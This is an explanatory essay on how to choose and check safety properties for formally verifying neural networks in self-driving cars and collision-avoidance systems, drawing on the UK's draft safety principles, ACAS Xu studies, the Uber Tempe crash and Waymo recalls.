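Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with them than without them. The government opened a consultation on its draft, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of committee correspondence (2026).

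The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver, although the Act allows a higher one. Several respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired. Others thought it already higher than the standard of an average driver. The Department agrees with the second group, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It adds that a higher standard would go beyond the planned UN regulation and would delay both deployment and its safety benefits.

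The Department also objects that nobody has defined a standard higher than "careful and competent", or a way to measure one. This argument is weak because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. Respondents mostly described the same behaviour for both standards.

The ten principles also describe behaviour; under one, vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively, with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action". Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering an assessment of automated lane-keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This definition is easier to test than the British wording, and probably more demanding.

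The draft contains no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The main reason is a lack of data, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose careful drivers injure a pedestrian once every 10 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as safe as they are, the probability that it injures nobody in $n$ miles is

$$e^{-n/10{,}000{,}000},$$

which falls to 5% only at about 30 million miles. Even a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive that far before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it is safer than careful drivers. A small British trial won't come close. The Department for Transport cites results from 56.7 million driverless miles by the American operator Waymo, but treats them as a comparison with average drivers.

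### Why a verifier can't use this standard

Suppose an analyst wants to turn "careful and competent" into a safety property for a pedestrian detector. A car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, when someone steps into the road. If the brakes can slow the car by 6.5 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts within 0.7 seconds needs

$$13.4 \times 0.7 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6.5} \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

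to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 34 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead, the first driver stops in time and the second doesn't. Whether the property has to cover this encounter depends on which of them counts as competent.

A careful driver might also have noticed a child at the kerb and slowed to 20 mph. Even with the slower reaction, that driver would stop within about 20 metres. Anticipating the hazard helps more here than reacting quickly, but a property about a single image can't express anticipation, because it depends on what the car did several seconds earlier.

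The phrase "careful and competent" leaves several decisions to the analyst. After choosing a reference driver, the analyst must work out how quickly the car has to recognise the pedestrian, given its own computers and brakes. As in the earlier sections, the analyst must also decide which images show a pedestrian, how much light and blur may vary, and which wrong answers are tolerable because the car would brake anyway.

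A single counterexample refutes a safety property, but the legal standard compares levels of safety, and the Department considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. A network can therefore violate a property in a car that meets the legal standard, or satisfy the property in a car that fails the standard because the danger lies in images outside the input set or in the steering.

### Who reviews the choices?

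Engineers from one company developed SMIRK's network, and engineers from another tested it. AMLAS requires this kind of independence for verification, and more of it for more critical networks. It recommends expert review or simulation for the earlier step of confirming that the requirements are right, but doesn't require independent reviewers. The people who chose the 93% requirement may therefore be the only ones who check whether it is high enough, even though independent testers check whether the network meets it.

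Reviewing the requirements can change them. Before training the final network, the SMIRK partners formally inspected the specification, with each reviewer reading it from an assigned perspective. The inspection added the requirements that pedestrians be recognised whatever their size and appearance. But the reviewers came from the organisations that built the system. Because the companies were worried about liability, the published account also mostly omits which partner contributed what. Readers can trace a threshold to the requirement it serves, but they often can't tell who proposed it.

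A regulator is more independent but sees the developer's choices later. Under the British scheme, a minister will authorise each type of vehicle, drawing on simulation, track tests and road tests. By then the developer has chosen the thresholds and trained the networks, so changing a requirement is expensive. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing the hazard analysis and thresholds before the developer trains the final network.

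The public can also take part, though mainly in deciding how requirements are worded. The British consultation was open to everyone and stated that no technical expertise was needed. It asked people whether they agreed with each principle, and few will object to requiring a car to detect hazards. It did not ask whether a detector may miss 7% of pedestrians in images from within 50 metres, which people might well disagree about. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) also invited non-members to comment on the draft aviation standard, for about six weeks. They could comment on more technical detail, but probably few people outside the industry did.

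### Should one body set the numbers?

One argument for defining safety properties centrally is that it would make products easier to compare. If one company allows its detector to miss 7% of pedestrians and another allows 1%, both can truthfully report that they met their requirements. With a common limit, or at least a common way of measuring, a buyer or regulator could compare them. The measure also needs a clear definition. For example, SMIRK's "accuracy" counts images without pedestrians in the total but never as successes, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

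Central definition also makes someone answerable. A minister who sets a limit can be questioned about it in Parliament, unlike an engineer who copies one from an example in a guidance document. Without official numbers, developers may borrow whatever is in print rather than think harder about their own, judging by SMIRK's 93%. The borrowed number would then become an unofficial standard that nobody has decided on.

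The argument against fixing a number in a standard is that the right number depends on the vehicle and where it is driven. The 50 metres for the crossing assumes a speed of 60 km/h and a damp road. The same distance would be excessive in a car park and too short on a fast rural road. The people who know a vehicle's brakes, camera and routes work for its developer. A fixed number could also discourage them from doing better than the minimum, or from looking for hazards that the standard doesn't mention.

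Standards are also slow to change. The aviation committee has been working since 2019, and a threshold that was ambitious then might be easy for a current network to meet. The Department for Transport makes the related argument that adding British requirements to international ones would raise costs and delay vehicles that could save lives. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that those vehicles are safer.

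These objections apply mainly to fixed distances and percentages, and are much weaker against a shared method for deriving such numbers. A regulator could specify the reaction time of the reference driver, the situations that every developer must analyse, and the groups of people for whom missed detections must be reported separately. Each developer would then calculate the detection distance for its own brakes and camera, and publish the calculation.

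Regulators could sensibly decide which groups of road users developers must consider. The draft British principles say that self-driving vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, but they don't list every group that counts. SMIRK's developers reported results separately for men, women and children. If a regulator had added road workers to that list, the developers would have had to explain why their system missed the road worker about 30 times as often as the woman.

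## What goes wrong when the property is badly chosen, and how can that be found out?

The verifier gives little help to a reviewer who doubts a property, because a proof of a badly chosen property looks like a proof of a good one. The input set may contain no realistic input. The network may satisfy its property while the aircraft it steers collides with another. The analyst may have left out a kind of road user, or the verifier's result may depend on a guessed number. There are checks for all of these faults, but each misses something.

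### Proofs about nothing

A counterexample must satisfy both the input and the output constraints, as *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) states. Formal-methods researchers call a property vacuous if no input meets its input constraints. The query is then unsatisfiable for every network, and the tool prints the same "unsat" as it would for a real proof.

A slip with units is enough to cause this. Take the toy pedestrian detector, which gives a picture of contrast $x$ the score $2x - 1$, and suppose that separate code first rescales the contrast to $z = (x - 0.5)/0.25$. The network itself then computes $0.5z$. The analyst wants to prove that it finds pedestrians at contrasts from 0.2 to 0.4. It finds none of them, since the scores run from −0.6 to −0.2. The correct range for $z$ is −1.2 to −0.4, but the analyst rescales only the upper limit and writes

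$$0.2 \le z \le -0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5z < 0.$$

No number is both at least 0.2 and at most −0.4, so the verifier returns "unsat", and a detector that misses every one of these pedestrians appears to have passed.

To find the mistake, the analyst can delete the output condition and search for any input that meets the remaining constraints. If the answer is still "unsat", the input set is empty. This check doesn't involve the network, so it takes almost no time for simple bounds, and a script can run it on every property file it generates.

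The check doesn't help if the set contains only impossible inputs. Suppose the analyst adds 0.5 instead of subtracting it. The range for $z$ becomes 2.8 to 3.6, which corresponds to contrasts of 1.2 to 1.4 on a scale that ends at 1. The solver easily finds such inputs, and the property holds for all of them. To catch the mistake, someone has to convert one of these inputs back into a contrast or a picture and look at it.

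They can also count how many recorded inputs lie in the input set. If a company has 10,000 pictures of pedestrians at dusk and the set contains none of them, a proof is little evidence of how the network handles pedestrians at dusk. Geng and colleagues in effect made such a count for neighbourhoods of MNIST digits.

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) avoids empty sets in a different way, by using small neighbourhoods of test images, each of which contains at least one real picture. The researchers would have preferred to cover all reasonable inputs, but could not say what counts as a reasonable handwritten digit. They reported the share of test images for which they could prove the property and compared it with an upper limit on that share, obtained from attacks. The gap between the two figures measures how good the verifier is, but not how many other digits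 the neighbourhoods contain.

### Giving the property a bad network

A useful property should rule out an obviously bad network. The simplest bad network gives the same answer to every input. An ACAS Xu network that always advised a strong right turn would satisfy property 3, which only forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. It would violate property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. An analyst should therefore check the bad network against every property, because it may satisfy one and violate another.

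The same test would have exposed the lane-marker property that any network could satisfy by always estimating 0.875.

Checking whether a property catches more specific faults takes more work, because an analyst has to build a network with each fault. For example, the analyst could train a copy of a pedestrian detector without night pictures, or make it ignore the left half of the image. If the faulty copy passes verification, the property doesn't test the missing ability. This method only works for faults that someone thinks of. A property may reject a detector that misses all pedestrians and still accept one that misses road workers.

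Another method is to change part of the property, keep the network the same, and verify again. If the result stays the same, that part may be redundant, or the analyst may have written it wrongly. According to Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, most algorithms for detecting vacuity check the effect of such changes.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example of a requirement that, at some moment in the next ten seconds, either the speed is above 100 or it rises above 80 within a further ten seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the limit of 100 has no effect, and whoever wrote the requirement probably meant something else. Software misses this redundancy if it treats "above 100" and "above 80" as unrelated statements, but finds it once "above 80" is split into speeds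 above 100 and speeds between 80 and 100.

Ben-David and Kupferman add that users sometimes find the results meaningless. Image networks would probably produce many meaningless results, because removing the bounds on one pixel in a corner of the sky will seldom change a verdict, and a picture has thousands of such pixels. The method is better suited to a property with five named measurements.

### Networks that pass and aircraft that collide

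None of the ten ACAS Xu properties covers a whole encounter. Closed-loop verification does, because it includes the cycle in which the networks give advice and the aircraft moves.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to try to prove that the cycle never leads to one. They define a near collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance at the same altitude.

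1. They divided all possible near collisions into small pieces, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Together with the previous advice and whether the aircraft were converging vertically, this made 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the rounded positions, speeds and headings from that earlier moment, and kept those for which the advice led towards the collision.
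4. They went back another second, and so on, until either nothing remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so the second outcome means that an ordinary encounter ends in a near collision.
5. They replayed the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft now missed each other, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

The method only ever runs the networks, so it doesn't matter how large they are or what kinds of layers they have.

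Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at a constant speed, and an aircraft that followed all advice exactly and at once. Even under these easy conditions, they found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute.

In one example, an aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the collision avoidance system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the advice. Designers often evaluate such systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near collisions. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause some collisions, as long as it prevents more.

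In another case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so the turn can come earlier, or perhaps adding an instruction not to turn.

In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured direction of the intruder jumps from −π to π. As with the heading limit in property 3, both numbers stand for the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

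The five networks for aircraft at the same altitude all satisfy property 3, but the system they form still permits collisions at the same altitude. This is partly because property 3 covers a band 300 feet wide, which a head-on intruder crosses in at most 0.155 seconds. The system gives new advice once a second, so at most about 15% of head-on encounters would produce even one input in the band.

The result also depends on which speeds the analyst includes.

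| Speeds in feet per second | Result |
|---|---|
| Own aircraft 200, intruder 185 | rounded system safe |
| Own aircraft 1,000 to 1,200 | rounded system safe |
| Own aircraft 950 to 1,000 | collision in the original system, at 964.1 |
| Full range, own aircraft 100 to 1,200 | many collisions in the original system |

The first row covers only one pair of speeds, and 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than an airliner cruises. Someone who read only the first two rows would still think well of the system.

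### What simulation missed, and what the closed loop assumes

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch produced about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft converged vertically, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. The simulated collisions mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In the same-altitude simulations, no collision occurred with the intruder's counterpart flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. The simulations showed that the system was unsafe, but gave a misleading picture of the conditions under which collisions could occur.

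Earlier simulations, which included sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. Because of the noise, nobody could tell whether the sensors or the system had caused a collision. Bak and Tran assumed perfect conditions, so the sensors can't have caused any collision in their analysis.

Their proofs are weaker evidence than their counterexamples. They replay each counterexample without rounding, so it applies to the original system, whereas a proof applies only to the system that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product so that the proof covers the system that flies, but the system's advice would usually be slightly worse.

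They also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a near collision could happen between two checks. The networks come from an early prototype, so the results don't apply to later versions of ACAS Xu.

"The aircraft must not collide" is a much easier requirement to agree on than the ten separate properties. But the analyst also has to supply a model of how the aircraft move, and that model can be wrong. For example, Bak and Tran's model doesn't cover an intruder that turns towards the aircraft. For a car with a camera, the model would also have to produce the next image after every movement, which brings back the problems with learned decoders and simulators.

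### A pedestrian outside the crossings

Accident and recall reports show how a situation missing from the requirements can go unnoticed for years. Uber and Waymo are not known to have formally verified the systems in the following cases, so the cases are evidence only of badly chosen requirements, not of failed proofs. A proof would have relied on the same requirements.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car going 39 mph struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had computed.

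| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
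| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software predicted her path from two unreliable inputs, the class it had assigned her and her earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel with the traffic, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Every time her class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road.

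The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and even doing so might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if their class stayed the same. The NTSB found that the design had no provision for jaywalking pedestrians.

When the software did recognise the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

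An earlier prediction would have changed this. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had already been tracking her for three seconds and was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits, which allowed braking to build up at 5 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared.

The NTSB named the operator as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and, to a lesser degree, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. The missing category is therefore one cause among several, and if the operator had been watching the road, it would probably have led only to a note in a test log.

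If an analyst had proved that this software classes every pedestrian on a crosswalk as a pedestrian, the proof would not have covered the woman in the Uber crash, because she was not on a crosswalk. A better property would require the predicted path of any moving object to continue its observed movement, even after the software changes the object's class. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

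### Stopping for a school bus, and moving out of its way

Waymo's recalls since 2024 involve a different mix of faults. American manufacturers file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo has had to explain in its reports what its cars did wrong.

The clearest case is Waymo's recall over school buses. In Texas and elsewhere, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature could treat a car waiting for the bus as obstructing it, and make the car move. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

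Both rules are sensible, and a separate test of each might pass. An analyst could find the conflict by writing them side by side. Let $B$ mean that a school bus has its signals on, and $I$ that the car believes it is in the way of a priority vehicle:

$$B \Rightarrow \text{stay}, \qquad I \Rightarrow \text{move}.$$

A solver can then look for a situation in which $B$ and $I$ are both true. One exists because the bus is itself a priority vehicle, so somebody has to decide which rule takes precedence. Waymo's correction gives precedence to staying.

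The feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. The behaviour appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The solver should therefore treat $I$ as free to be true or false, instead of relying on the current prediction software to keep it false. The method works only for rules that someone has written in terms of named facts, which is a serious limit. A rule that a network has learned from driving data would not appear in the list.

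When NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it wanted to know how the company had designed the system to comply with school-bus laws, as well as how the cars behaved. The question about design is the right one to ask a developer, since the answer would show which rules the developer had considered.

The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No" and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The rule may have been correct this time, but it depended on the worker's answer, which was wrong. A proof that the car stays stopped when the signals are active would have the same weakness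 if the car relied on a person to report whether they were active.

### Hazards the cars detected and hazards they did not

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide, including the perception system giving the pole a "low damage score". The software had classed a solid pole as something a car can hit without much harm, which resembles defining a category of tolerated errors too broadly.

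Waymo's cars also collided with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the cars detected or responded to the objects, so it is unclear whether checking a perception property would have caught the problem.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down and drove in. A network could therefore have satisfied a property that required it to detect floods, even though the car responded wrongly.

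While Waymo worked on a permanent solution, it narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive, to exclude places and weather with a high risk of flooding on high-speed roads. This is legitimate because the cars stay out of those conditions. If an analyst only removed flooded roads from the input set of a proof, the proof would get easier, but the cars would still drive onto flooded roads.

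In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered closed motorway sections in 13 known cases. In seven of those cases, the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have entered the closed sections because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or because they didn't recognise the construction zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

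The recalls suggest that an analyst who specifies only what a network must recognise will miss many failures, because the fault often lies in what the car does next. But recalls are a biased sample, since they include only problems that someone noticed and reported. They don't show how often Waymo's requirements were right, or how its cars compare with human drivers; in the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

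### Looking for situations nobody listed

Standards call for developers to analyse hazards, but the quality of that analysis depends on what the participants think of. Listing cases in a table can help. Uber's software had four classes of object. For each class, the team could have asked what the software predicts if the object stands still, moves with the traffic or moves across the road, both on a crosswalk and away from one. The team could have worked through these 24 combinations in an afternoon. In the row for "other", every prediction would have been "standing still", even for moving objects.

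If the system reclassifies an object several times in a recorded drive while the object moves along a continuous path, the object probably doesn't fit the classes well, because a real object rarely turns from a vehicle into a bicycle. A script can search for such objects without new labels, and a person can look at the worst cases. If testing had included encounters like the one with the woman in Tempe, this search would have flagged them.

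Driving logs may not reveal a missing case, even when they cover many trips. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. A log records only what has happened, and it omits objects that the sensors never detected. The table of combinations covers situations that have never occurred, but only in terms the team already uses. If "chain across the road" isn't one of the listed objects, no combination will include it. Incident reports from other companies help because they can name objects the team hasn't listed.

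### Where does the verdict change?

Sometimes a property covers the right situations but a number in it is badly chosen. An analyst who has proved local robustness at ε = 0.01 should want to know whether it also holds at 0.011.

An analyst can find the radius at which the verdict changes by repeating the verification with different values. Every input set contains all the smaller ones around the same image, so a proof at one radius also holds for every smaller radius, and a counterexample also counts for every larger one. The analyst can therefore start with one radius that passes and one that fails, test the midpoint, and continue with the half in which the verdict changes. Ten runs narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

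For the toy detector, the answer is a formula. Let $c$ be the lowest contrast in the input set and $s$ the score that the property requires. The property holds exactly when

$$2c - 1 \ge s.$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $s = 0$, the contrast could drop by 0.1 before the property failed. With $c = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, any drop would make the property fail, even one to $c = 0.59$. Both analysts would report a proof, but only the first would still hold after a small correction to the camera data.

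A real verifier will also run out of time on some values, leaving a gap in the results. For example, it might prove the property up to 0.006, find a counterexample from 0.011 and reach no answer in between. This is more informative than a single verdict. In Marzari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, doubling the radius cut the number of strictly proved cases from 46 to 27.

Bak and Tran also found that the original system is unsafe when its own aircraft flies at 964 feet per second, and that the rounded system is safe at 1,000 feet per second and above. An engineer can compare those figures with the speeds of the aircraft the system is meant for.

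In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the boundary is the number of splits after which the verifier's lower bound on how far the network is from violating the property becomes positive, which proves the property for that part of the problem. It doesn't show whether the property was badly chosen, although the title sounds like a method for finding that out.

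Existing tools check the bound after every split. Ren and colleagues skip ahead. One of their two methods takes steps of growing size until the bound is positive and then searches backwards for the boundary. The other extends a straight line. If the bound is −6 at the start and −2 after four splits, the line reaches zero at

$$4 \times \frac{-6}{-6 - (-2)} = 6 \text{ splits},$$

so the tool tries six next. This works because the bound usually rises with every split.

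Both methods were tested on 500 problems with digits and small photographs. The straight-line method reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and the stepping method reduced it by about 4%. In the worst case, the straight-line method was 16.7% slower because it overshot and had to go back. The straight-line method proved 373 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 364.

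This saves perhaps two runs for an analyst who wants to test ten values of ε, but it doesn't show at which ε the verdict changes. The lower bound itself can be of some use. If a verifier has shown that the score exceeds the threshold by at least 0.1 on the whole input set, the property also holds with a threshold 0.1 higher, so no new run is needed. The true margin may be larger, since a verifier usually stops as soon as the bound is positive.

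Such searches become impractical when many numbers vary together. Property 3 contains seven limits, and trying every combination of ten values for each would take ten million runs. An analyst will therefore vary one or two at a time and may miss a combination that matters.

The search also can't determine which value is right. If the verdict changes at 0.011, somebody still has to find out from the camera or the road whether the network must tolerate 0.01 or 0.02. Adopting the largest value that passes instead would repeat the circular choice of the lowest fire intensity in veriFIRE. To avoid that temptation, the team should write down the required value and the reason for it before anyone runs the search.

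### Would another analyst have written the same property?

Varying a number in a property shows how much the verdict depends on that number, but not how much it depends on who wrote the rest of the property. Marzari and colleagues published one set of categories for CIFAR-10, and SMIRK's developers published one set of thresholds, so neither case shows how much a second team's choices would have differed.

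Katz and colleagues specified properties of individual pieces of advice given by the ACAS Xu networks, and proved most of them. Bak and Tran examined the same networks, but specified that no collisions should occur, and found many. The difference shows how much can depend on the choice of property. It doesn't measure how often analysts disagree, because Bak and Tran knew the earlier properties and deliberately chose something else.

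The car in Tempe contained two specifications for emergency braking. Volvo had equipped it with a system that brakes to prevent a collision or make it less severe. Uber's software, which switched Volvo's system off, braked hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors. Uber and Volvo had a technical reason not to run both systems at once, since the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not have given one system priority.

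A team can deliberately look for disagreements about the property by having two analysts write it independently from the same product description. A solver then searches for an input that only one of the two input sets contains. If one analyst included contrasts of 0.6 and above and the other 0.4 and above, the solver might return a picture with a contrast of 0.5, and the two can discuss whether a car will meet pedestrians who look like that. They can also search for an output that only one of them accepts.

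Checking the network against both properties also shows whether the choice between them matters. If both hold, the disagreement makes no difference for now, though it may after the next round of training. If only one holds, the safety claim depends on the disputed judgement, and the team can spend its time resolving it.

Agreement between analysts is harder to interpret than disagreement, because they may share the same assumptions. Two verification researchers may both choose a perturbation bound of 8/255 because they have read the same papers, and two engineers at one company may both assume that people cross at crosswalks. The comparison works better when the analysts have different backgrounds. For example, a school-bus driver can't write a formula for a solver, but could have told Waymo's engineers that a waiting car is not in the way.
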